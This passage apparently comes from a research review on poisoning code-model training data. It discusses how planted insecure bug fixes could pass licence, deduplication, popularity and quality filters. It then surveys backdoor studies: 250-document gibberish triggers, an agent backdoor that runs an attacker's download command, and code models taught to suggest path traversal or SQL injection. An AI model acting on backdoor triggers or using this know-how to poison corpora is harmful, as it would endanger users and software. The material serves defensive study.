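Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern corpus, and that Carlini and colleagues did not track altered material through the filters developers apply before training.

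### Licences, duplicates and broken files

Licence filters are meant to keep developers out of legal trouble and don't check whether code is secure. The first version of the corpus, described in *The Stack* (2022), included only code under permissive licences, which let others reuse it with few conditions. Its successor also includes code with no stated licence, but excludes commercial code and code whose licence requires derived work to stay open. A fix to an existing project normally falls under that project's licence, so the filter treats secure and insecure fixes alike.

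Licence checks also don't reliably show where code came from. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) traced files through a research archive that covers nearly all public projects. They found that 11.3% of the files in the most heavily cleaned version of The Stack v2 also appeared in other projects. For 62% of those shared files, the project listed in the corpus as the origin was not the one where they found the earliest copy. Someone who discovered a planted fix in one project and tried to remove every copy from the corpus could therefore miss many of them by searching by project name.

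Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes computing time and makes models worse. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-duplicates, Lozhkov and colleagues in effect cut each file into overlapping runs of five words or symbols and compare the sets of runs. If *A* and *B* are the sets for two files, their similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together:

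J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The method estimates how similar files are from short summaries of them, because comparing every pair directly would take too long. It groups files whose similarity is about 0.7 or more and keeps one from each group.

A bug fix usually falls well within that limit. Suppose a file has 1,000 different runs and a fix replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. The old and new versions share 980 runs out of 1,020, so their similarity is about 0.96. If one project has the fix and another still has the old file, the procedure treats them as duplicates. It keeps the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, and uses the date of the latest commit to break ties. Security plays no part in the choice, so the procedure might discard a planted fix and keep a sound older version, or do the opposite. It also reduces the number of copies, so an insecure file in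 hundreds of forks may count only once.

Deduplication removes a large share of the collected code. Near-duplicates made up 38.6% of the files in the permissively licensed collection behind *The Stack*. In *Seed-Coder*, deduplication and a syntax check together cut the raw volume of GitHub code by about 98%.

A syntax check rejects files that break the rules of their programming language. This removes damaged and unfinished code, but insecure code usually follows those rules. For example, the lines that someone slipped into a copy of the Linux kernel in 2003 would have passed because they were valid code.

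Lozhkov and colleagues used simple rules to drop files with extremely long lines, files that were mostly numbers or encoded data, and files that another program had generated. Such rules may well catch some of the scrambled malware that campaigns like PolinRider add to stolen repositories, but a planted fix is a small piece of readable code in an ordinary file.

Lozhkov and colleagues scanned for malware later in the process, using ClamAV, a free virus scanner, with extra lists of malware signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files. The scan covered source code, pull requests and issues, and removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. This is a sensible defence against known malware, but a missing permission check in a medical records program has no such signature. The team also removed passwords and access keys that programmers had published by mistake, to protect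 their privacy. *Every Sample Matters* lists "security sanitization" among its cleaning steps, but the description that follows covers formatting rules, duplicates and toxic content, and doesn't mention searching for vulnerabilities.

### Thresholds for repositories

Some developers accept only repositories that other people seem to use. The limits vary a great deal, even between published recipes.

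| Source and type of data | Minimum for a repository | Other selection described |
|---|---|---|
| *Seed-Coder*, commits | 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of activity | Deduplication and preprocessing |
| Qin and colleagues, code files | 10 stars | A model-based quality filter |
| Lozhkov and colleagues, code files | No minimum popularity | Licence, file format, duplicates, malware |
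| Lozhkov and colleagues, pull requests | No minimum popularity | Approval or merging, licence, automated accounts, malware |

The row with the 10-star minimum comes from *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese project that published its whole pretraining recipe. The researchers treat having 10 stars as a sign that a community has adopted a repository. Ten stars is a low threshold, and they gathered about 187 billion tokens of code using it.

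The *Seed-Coder* limits are much stricter. They exclude new repositories and ones that almost nobody uses, so they would filter out most projects that an adversary set up just to publish planted fixes. Fake stars would meet only one of the four conditions.

A threshold on stars or age applies to the whole repository, though, so it can't screen out individual commits in an accepted project. An established project therefore relies on its maintainers to catch a planted fix in review. Review makes it harder to plant one, but the Linux clean-up showed that some faulty commits still get through.

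It is also unclear how well popularity predicts code quality. Jahanshahi and Mockus cite earlier work suggesting that selecting code by stars or forks does little to improve training data. Popular projects may get more scrutiny, which would make a planted fix less likely to last, but none of these recipes includes a comparison of how many security flaws remain in projects above and below its threshold.

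### Quality scores

A newer kind of filter uses a language model to judge the code. *Seed-Coder* used an existing model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, to score 222,066 randomly chosen files from 0 to 10. It then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, because running the large one on every file would have been too expensive. After the small model scored the whole collection, *Seed-Coder* removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth.

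The large model rated four qualities:

- readability: useful comments, consistent names and conventional formatting
- modularity: short functions that each have a clear purpose
- clarity: little repetition or leftover debugging code
- reusability: complete, working code that others could easily build into their own projects

None of the four criteria is security. The definition of reusability does include having no logical errors, and some security flaws are logical errors, so the scorer may catch a few. The team gives the example of a tidy, well-commented function that returns the wrong description for some temperatures, and argues that a model can detect such mistakes where a simple hand-written rule would not. But they don't report testing whether it detects a missing permission check. Since the filter removes only about a tenth of the files, an insecure file that is otherwise clean and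 well organised has a good chance of staying in.

The scorer also rates entire files, whereas a fix may change only two lines. *Seed-Coder* mentions using model-based filters on commits too, but its detailed account of the commit data describes only the repository limits, deduplication and preprocessing.

*Every Sample Matters* adds a test of how new data affects a model. The team trains a small model with and without each new dataset, and accepts the dataset only if it improves the model's results on coding benchmarks. Like other tests of coding skill, this would probably miss data that teaches good programming along with one insecure habit.

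### Known flaws in a cleaned corpus

Jahanshahi and Mockus also measured how many flaws such filters leave behind. For each file in The Stack v2, they checked whether any public project had later changed that exact version. They counted the change as a bug fix if its commit message contained words such as "fix" or "error". If the message gave a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly reported vulnerability, they assumed the earlier version was vulnerable.

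In the most heavily cleaned version of the corpus, about 9 million of the 87 million files had a newer version somewhere. About 14% of those newer versions came from apparent bug fixes. Later commits that named a known vulnerability had changed 19,944 of the files, and those commits mentioned 6,947 different CVE numbers. That is only about one file in 4,400, but these were the easiest flaws to find, since programmers had already labelled and corrected them in public. Half of the commits that updated files in the corpus dated from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before the corpus came out.

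The count could be too low or too high. Many programmers repair a vulnerability without mentioning its number, and the method misses those repairs. But a commit that repairs one file often changes others that were never vulnerable. When the researchers checked 20 of the apparent bug fixes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. They did not test whether the flawed files made any model write worse code.

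These flaws were presumably accidents, but they show that obviously insecure code can get through licence checks, deduplication and the other filters. A planted flaw that nobody had discovered would have no CVE number, so this kind of search would not find it. The researchers propose automatically replacing old files in a corpus with their corrected versions. That should remove many accidental flaws, but it works only if the later change is sound. They acknowledge that an update can introduce new bugs, as a planted fix would.

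### Rewriting by a model

Some developers no longer train only on the text they collected. Qin and colleagues sort data processing into ten levels, from 0 to 9. Up to level 3, the developer only collects, converts and selects documents. At level 4, a language model removes clutter and repairs damaged text, but must keep the meaning the same. Processing at higher levels adds explanations or produces new material. The team rewrote much of its scientific and mathematical text but left real GitHub code at level 3. It also trained on 171 billion tokens of model-written questions and answers about short pieces of code.

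Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives rewriting. They put several kinds of poison into web pages that had already passed quality filters, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each page in the style of an encyclopedia. False or slanted claims in normal prose, such as a claim that one brand is better than its rival, survived in 65.3% of the documents. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2%, and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. When they planted harmful answers with a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70% of the documents but the trigger in only 6.7%.

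Rewriting thus removed text that looked strange and kept most of the text that made sense. A planted fix also makes sense, since it is working code with an ordinary explanation, so a model that rewrote it faithfully would keep the flaw. A model told to improve the code might repair it. Graf and colleagues tested only prose, so their two-thirds figure doesn't show how often either would happen. Recipes that let a model rephrase commit messages, such as daVinci-Dev, can leave the code change itself as the contributor wrote it.

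### The chance of getting all the way through

The main purpose of the same study was to estimate how much planted text would reach a finished corpus. The researchers considered public comments on web pages and broke the process into three steps:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can add text to a page. If an outsider can, P(captured) is the chance that the text remains after a program collects the page and strips out menus and other clutter. P(not filtered) is the chance that the text then passes the developer's filters.

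For the first number, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%. They did not post anything on real websites. Instead they replaced existing comments in stored copies with test text of about 38 words, and 71.9% of these survived the conversion to plain text. The filters came in three groups. General rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of what was left, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.5%. The whole calculation is then

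0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. This is roughly one page in 750, and about twice Wikipedia's share of the corpus that the researchers used for comparison.

The comparison with Wikipedia makes the figure sound more alarming than it is, because the figure is the share of all pages that would be affected if somebody managed to post on every page with comments. Many of those pages require an account. In a larger sample, the researchers found forms that needed no account on 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, fewer than a quarter. They also acknowledge that websites may have defences against automated posting that don't show in a stored copy. The filters offered little specific protection against planted text, though. Pages with ordinary comments passed them 7.2% of the time, and the rate didn't change significantly when the researchers replaced those comments with planted text.

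They tried the same analysis on advertisements, which also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but this route failed. Of more than a million advertising slots in stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when someone opens the page in a browser. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages with a program that acts like a browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but usually inside separate frames whose text the program could not read. A few slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. Content that visitors can see on a website may therefore never reach the training data.

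The study then trained small models on planted comments, which shifted the models' preferences between brands. Its figures for inclusion cannot be applied to bug fixes, however. Anyone can post in an open comment box, but a fix to somebody else's project needs the maintainers' approval. Developers collect commits as structured records, so they don't need to strip menus from a web page and risk losing text. The filters also differ, since a comment on a travel blog faces an English-language test, while a commit may be excluded if its repository has too few stars. A comment passes or fails with the page around it, whereas a fix may enter a corpus as a commit, as part of a pull request, or as two lines in the latest copy of a file.

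Graf and colleagues give no comparable estimate for code, and neither do the published accounts of The Stack v2, *Seed-Coder* or the other code corpora described above. Those accounts report how much material each filter removed in total, but not how often a plausible but insecure fix gets through. Multiplying the totals from different projects would not give that rate.

Outsiders lack even the totals for closed models. Qin and colleagues write that the developers of many downloadable models, including Llama and Qwen, also withhold important details of their pretraining data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies check their training code for vulnerabilities or which repositories they accept.

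## How many poisoned documents a model needs, and whether the effect lasts

If planted fixes reached a training corpus, they would be a few documents among a great many. Researchers have measured how much poison it takes to change a language model's behaviour, and whether later training removes the change. The largest of these experiments planted behaviours that are easier to measure, such as gibberish, a sudden switch to German, a brand preference or a fixed command, rather than bug fixes.

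The amount of poison needed might depend on the poison rate or on the absolute number of poisoned documents. Suppose a model picks up a planted behaviour only if a share ε of its training data is poisoned. For a corpus of *N* tokens, the number of poisoned tokens needed is then

*k* = ε*N*

and it grows with the corpus. At a rate of 0.1%, the 15.1 trillion tokens behind the largest K2-Horizon model would have to include about 15 billion poisoned ones, which few adversaries could supply. If a fixed number is enough, *k* stays the same however much clean data the developer adds, and a bigger corpus gives no protection.

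### Four behaviours at a fixed rate

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean data, using supervised fine-tuning and preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers.

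The researchers planted four behaviours in separate models. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may contain private instructions) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour a chosen product or state a chosen falsehood.

All but one of these behaviours measurably survived the clean training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones. Under a hand-written attack, poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did. The planted preferences and falsehoods consistently shifted the models' answers in the intended direction.

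The backdoor for harmful requests did not last. The poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones, although the trigger often made them incoherent. Safety training may have removed this behaviour and left the others because it teaches a model to refuse such requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, after fairly short training, may simply not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour.

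The gibberish behaviour still survived when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, or about 1 million tokens, but the researchers did not test the other behaviours below 0.1%. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned tokens changed in step with the poisoning rate, and the results could not show whether the rate or the number mattered.

### 250 documents at every size

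Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text.

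For each of the eight combinations of model and corpus, the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained each setup with three random seeds, which vary chance details such as the order of the data, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

The planted behaviour was the gibberish backdoor from the earlier study. To detect it, the researchers ran each model on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

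The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest corpus, which had 260 billion tokens, and 0.0035% of the standard amount of text for the 600-million-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well in both cases, even though the rates differed by a factor of more than 20. Models of different sizes also learned the behaviour at similar points in training, when they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

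Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, though it needed more of them when many fell in the same training step.

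The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn to switch to German in more than 80% of tests, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In formulas the researchers fitted to their fine-tuning results, the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely grows. They caution that other formulas would fit the same results.

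These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a large corpus dilutes poison until it is harmless. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. But the largest corpus tested was about a sixtieth the size of K2-Horizon's, so applying the result to current models means assuming that the pattern continues well beyond that size.

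### Damage to the model as a whole

The poison rate still matters if the aim is to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design and training length. They measured how much worse the poisoned models predicted clean text, as a relative increase in perplexity Δ, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

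Δ ≈ *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>

*C* is a constant, and the exponent *a* sets how fast the damage grows. Doubling the poison rate doubles the damage if *a* is 1 and quadruples it if *a* is 2. Under the usual smoothness assumptions *a* should be 2, but Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with the model's size and training length. Most of the paper is a mathematical account of how that can happen. The researchers prove it for a simplified model and treat the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

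The experiments behind this law used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies and did not measure whether any backdoor worked. According to the paper, the law may also fail at very low poison rates. Still, the law gives little reason to think that a few hundred poisoned documents would noticeably lower a model's general quality.

### Whether the behaviour fades

The 72 models were only pretrained, so we can't tell from them whether a finished chatbot would keep the gibberish backdoor. Souly and colleagues separately tested whether the German backdoor in Pythia would fade. Once it worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell.

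How quickly the effect faded depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training data. With one mixture, the effect faded faster at first than with another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. In a related test, they trained a model on only poisoned data for five steps near the end of a 143,000-step run. The success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the last.

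Fine-tuning was more effective. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers gave the poisoned Pythia model up to 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, which brought the attack's success rate to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%, but not to zero.

These examples taught the model the opposite of the planted behaviour. Developers can do this on purpose only if they know roughly what to correct, as they do with harmful requests. A developer who doesn't know about a particular planted coding flaw might still correct it by chance, by training the model on secure code of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues' general chatbot training included no such corrections for gibberish, and the gibberish survived. The two studies are therefore compatible, and both suggest that the content of later training matters more than the amount.

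### An agent that runs a planted command

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a command-line agent run one fixed command when a trigger appeared in its task. The command would download a program from an attacker's server and run it. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, and all later training was clean.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks to turn each model into an agent. This sequence is much more realistic than a single round of fine-tuning, although production models go through far more training.

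At the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, and on 10.5% with the other. For the more effective kind, the figure had been 92.0% after fine-tuning and 91.3% after preference training, so the later stages did almost nothing to remove the behaviour.

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who can reach many users and needs only one of them, but it overstates the risk to a single user. On a single try, the agent produced the command 50.9% of the time with the first kind of trigger and 1.8% with the second.

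The gap between the two counts also shows that success was uneven. If every try had the same chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>32</sup>

For *q* = 1.8% this comes to about 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. So a small group of prompts must account for most of the successes, and on most prompts the agent never produced the command.

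Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, no finished agent produced the planted command. On versions of the attack prompts without the trigger, the agents produced it in at most 0.06% of tries. Models trained without poison never produced it, even when the trigger was present, so the poison caused the behavior.

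### Why 250 is not a general number

The 0.1% rate in those runs meant roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller numbers, running each setting once because of the cost. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
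|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.0–0.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The runs with 50,000 documents all used the less effective kind of trigger, while the other rows mix the two kinds. The 1.4% in the middle row is for a poison rate of 0.0005%, so a trace of the behaviour can survive at a very low poison rate. But on a single try, the agent produced the command only 0.07% of the time.

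The command never appeared in models trained with 250 poisoned documents, although that number had been enough to plant gibberish at every model size. This doesn't prove that a command is harder to plant than gibberish, because Souly and colleagues measured their models right after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured theirs after three further stages of training. The 250 documents may never have planted the command, or the later clean training may have erased it.

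The bottom row is hard to fit to any simple rule. The same 50,000 documents gave 20.8% in the middle-sized model and 0.8% in the largest, whose corpus was two and a half times as big. The poison rate may matter for this behaviour after all, but it is at least as likely that single runs are unreliable. At the full dose, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with this kind of trigger ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, so the run with a tenth as many documents gave a higher figure than all three.

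The content of the poison mattered as much as the amount. Hu and colleagues prepared two sets of documents that made up the same share of the corpus. In the 4-billion-parameter model, with the same kind of trigger, one set produced the 92.7% result and the other produced 3.2%. A document count is therefore of little use without a description of what the documents contain and what they are supposed to teach.

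*SilentCall* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it measured a backdoor directly after fine-tuning. The backdoor made an agent secretly call one of its tools. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000.

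That is more than ten times the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Differences in the models and training settings could explain part of the gap. In Souly and colleagues' tests, changing only the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example alters the model, raised the number needed from 20 to 90. In *SilentCall*, near the threshold for a working backdoor, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the random seed, and the developer's usual measure of training progress did not reveal it.

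Together, the results suggest that each behaviour has its own threshold, which depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data, and that harder behaviours have higher thresholds. Souly and colleagues left open whether harder behaviours need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that their result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model.

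### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size. At a rate of 0.1% and with the more effective trigger type, the finished agents produced the command on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. They expect leading models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm this.

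Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted web comments would get into a corpus, found the opposite trend. They trained models of five sizes on text that favoured one company over a rival, using three pairs of companies, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples. This table shows how many percentage points the poison moved the models towards the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size, at a poison rate of 0.1%.

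| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All the models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it, even though they were trained on more poisoned text. The researchers used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so at a fixed poisoning rate the largest model's training data contained 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest's.

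The studies differ in several ways that could explain the contradiction:

- **The trigger.** Hu and colleagues' behaviour depended on a trigger that the clean training data did not call up, so later training had little occasion to correct it. The brand preference had no trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning could wear it down.
- **The measurement.** Hu and colleagues counted commands that the agent wrote, and one success in 32 tries was enough. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to two ready-made answers, which can reveal a slight leaning that would seldom change what the model writes.
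- **The models.** The two ranges overlap only between about 0.6 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. A 65-million-parameter model is too small to be much use as an assistant, and its behaviour may say little about larger ones.
- **The corpus.** In their main runs, Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens and the same poison. In the other study, the corpus and the amount of poison grew with the model.

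The trigger seems the most important of these, but nobody has changed it while keeping the rest fixed. Zhang and colleagues found a third pattern, in which larger models leaked more of their prompts but the other behaviours showed no clear trend with size. It is too early to conclude that larger models are generally safer or easier to poison.

Graf and colleagues' results before fine-tuning also fit the idea that the absolute amount of poisoned data matters. Their 65-million-parameter model, at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and their 709-million-parameter model, at 0.001%, were each trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. The models' preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively, although the second model's training corpus was about 11 times as large.

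### From a fixed command to a flawed fix

Hu and colleagues planted a single fixed piece of text. They did not test code with subtle vulnerabilities tailored to each codebase, which they consider a particularly worrying case. A planted fix would fall somewhere between these two cases. Its flaw could be simple, such as a missing permission check, but the model would have to reproduce it in projects with different names, structures and programming languages.

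Clean training data would also counteract a planted fix more than it did most of these backdoors. The trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiments almost never appears in ordinary text, so hardly any clean document taught the model to respond to it differently. But a common kind of bug may have thousands of legitimate fixes in the corpus, and most of them probably keep the permission check. The ratio of planted fixes to sound ones might therefore matter more than the number of planted fixes.

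The closest test of this is Zhang and colleagues' experiment with falsehoods, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. The models shifted towards these claims even though clean text contradicts them. But Zhang and colleagues tested only a poison rate of 0.1%, so it is unknown whether a small fixed number of documents could have the same effect.

The timing also differs, because in the published recipes for code models, most bug fixes arrive late in pretraining or in mid-training, when less clean training remains to weaken what the model has learned from them. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end, and needed about the same amount of poison each time. None of these experiments included a mid-training stage, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison would persist differently there.

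## Experiments that taught code models to write insecure code

Since 2020, researchers have trained code models on deliberately insecure examples and counted how often the models then wrote the same flaws. Many of these attacks worked, often without making the models noticeably worse at ordinary programming. But most of the researchers put their examples straight into a small training set or trained the model themselves, which gave them much more control than an attacker who can only publish a fix and wait for developers to train on it.

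Most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and used models that are now obsolete, so their success rates can't be taken as estimates for current systems. The results are still useful for comparing which kinds of flaw the models learned to write.

### Poison in the main training data

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, built two systems that suggest how to finish a line of code. Both learned from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories, to which the researchers added insecure files. One used the design of GPT-2, an early language model. The other copied Pythia, a Microsoft code editor's completion system (not the open language model of the same name). Each system took 12 to 15 hours to train on a single graphics card.

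The added files promoted three bad choices: an encryption mode that leaves patterns in the data visible, an outdated protocol for secure connections, and too few rounds of computation when turning a password into a key. The researchers made 800 insecure files for each flaw, very roughly 0.3% of the files in the corpus.

The results varied widely by model and by insecure setting. After the attacks, the GPT-2 system suggested the weak password setting first in 75.7% of cases, up from 0.4%, and the bad encryption mode first in 16.2%, up from 0%. It suggested the outdated protocol first slightly less often, in 0.8% of cases, down from 2.8%. In Pythia, the protocol attack raised the rate from 0% to 59.5%, while the encryption attack reached only 1.3%. The researchers also tried to confine the effect to chosen projects, but it appeared in others too. The GPT-2 system suggested the bad encryption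 mode first in 54.9% of cases in the chosen projects and in 23.1% elsewhere.

Neither system got worse at ordinary suggestions. The GPT-2 system's top five suggestions included the right completion 92.7% of the time, the same as without poisoning.

Schuster and colleagues' test is the closest of these experiments to an outsider's position, because none of the later ones poisoned a general code corpus in this way. It still differs a good deal from planting bug fixes. The poison averaged about 350,000 lines, roughly 20 times the size of a typical repository in the data, whereas a bug fix may change two lines. Schuster and colleagues also tested the systems right after this training, with no later stage that might have weakened the effect.

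### Poison in fine-tuning sets

Later researchers mostly poisoned the smaller data set used to adapt a pretrained model to a task. Several also hid the poison from tools that scan training data for insecure code.

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, fine-tuned CodeGen, an open code model from the company Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files. Of these, 160 were poisoned, or 0.2%. The researchers tested four flaws, one at a time:

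- cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that a stranger has typed into it
- path traversal, where a program hands out files from folders that should be private
- unsafe deserialization, where loading a data file can run commands hidden in it
- SQL injection, where text typed by a user changes a database query

For each flaw, the researchers took 40 files the model had not seen, cut each one off just before the programmer's safe choice, and asked the model to continue it ten times. With the plainest form of poison, the 350-million-parameter model wrote the flaw at least once for 41.9% of the files, averaged over the four flaws, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model did so for 35.4%. A better-hidden form roughly halved both figures. The programming task itself triggered these attacks, without any strange cue, and a planted fix would work in much the same way.

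Before any poisoning, the small model already produced the path traversal flaw for 12.5% of the files and the SQL flaw for 2.5%. So poisoning doesn't account for all of the measured success, at least for path traversal.

When the researchers doubled the number of clean files and kept the same 160 poisoned ones, the rate fell only from 41.9% to 36.3%. This fits the later finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. But longer training weakened the effect. In the path traversal test, the success rate dropped from 72.5% after two passes through the data to 45% after ten, even though the model saw the poisoned files again on every pass. The researchers had expected the opposite and had no firm explanation.

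The researchers checked for side effects with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. After three training passes, the small poisoned models solved 14.6% of the problems within 50 tries, compared with 17.7% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The larger poisoned models did slightly better than their clean counterpart. Scores like these would not have revealed the poisoning.

*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the same small model and again poisoned 160 of 80,000 fine-tuning files. Its attack, CodeBreaker, added an explicit trigger. In the main test, on cross-site scripting, the models wrote the flaw in 95 to 185 of 400 completions when the trigger was present and in at most 2 of 400 when it was not. The range covers three versions of the poison and one to three passes through the data. With other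 kinds of trigger, after one pass, the models also wrote the flaw in 30 to 80 of 400 completions without the trigger. Each count is the highest from three randomness settings. The attack did not lower HumanEval scores.

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, tested seven flaws and larger CodeGen models, usually with 2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. They measured both the share of completions that were insecure and the share of prompts for which at least one of ten completions was insecure. In one test with 0.2% of the data poisoned, these shares were 13% and 35%. The figures from Aghakhani and colleagues use the second measure, which gives higher rates.

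The next table gives the stricter measure, the share of completions, for the six flaws that Rubel and colleagues tested with their main new attack. The trigger was present in every case.

| Flaw | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 64% | 77% | 73% |
| Insecure encryption mode | 57% | 69% | 13% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 41% | 14% | 12% |
| Unchecked security certificate | 17% | 15% | 22% |
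| Weak password hashing | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The attack's success depended far more on the flaw than on the size of the model. The largest model chose the insecure encryption mode 13% of the time with the trigger and 12% without it, so the attack had little or no effect in that case. General performance barely changed, although the researchers suspect that suggestions involving the targeted functions got worse.

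One plausible explanation for the failures is that, as Rubel and colleagues point out, the insecure code for cross-site scripting and unchecked certificates is a rare way to do a common job. Aghakhani and colleagues found their insecure code for cross-site scripting 7 times in 18,310 public repositories, compared with 504 times for path traversal, and cross-site scripting was the hardest of their four flaws to plant. A model seems to learn a flaw more easily when many programmers already make the same mistake. A planted fix that repeats a common mistake would have this advantage, but the model might make that mistake even without the fix.

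Rarity can't be the full explanation, because Yan and colleagues planted cross-site scripting in the small CodeGen model with a tenth of the other team's poison rate. The two teams presented the flaw to the model differently, and that evidently mattered more than the amount of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues saw something similar with their planted command.

Each team also made its poison from many slightly altered copies of between 10 and 40 original files. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that removing near-duplicates, which many developers do, would counter such poison. When they repeated some tests without near-duplicates, the share of insecure completions generally fell, but several attacks still worked.

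### Swapping safe code for unsafe code

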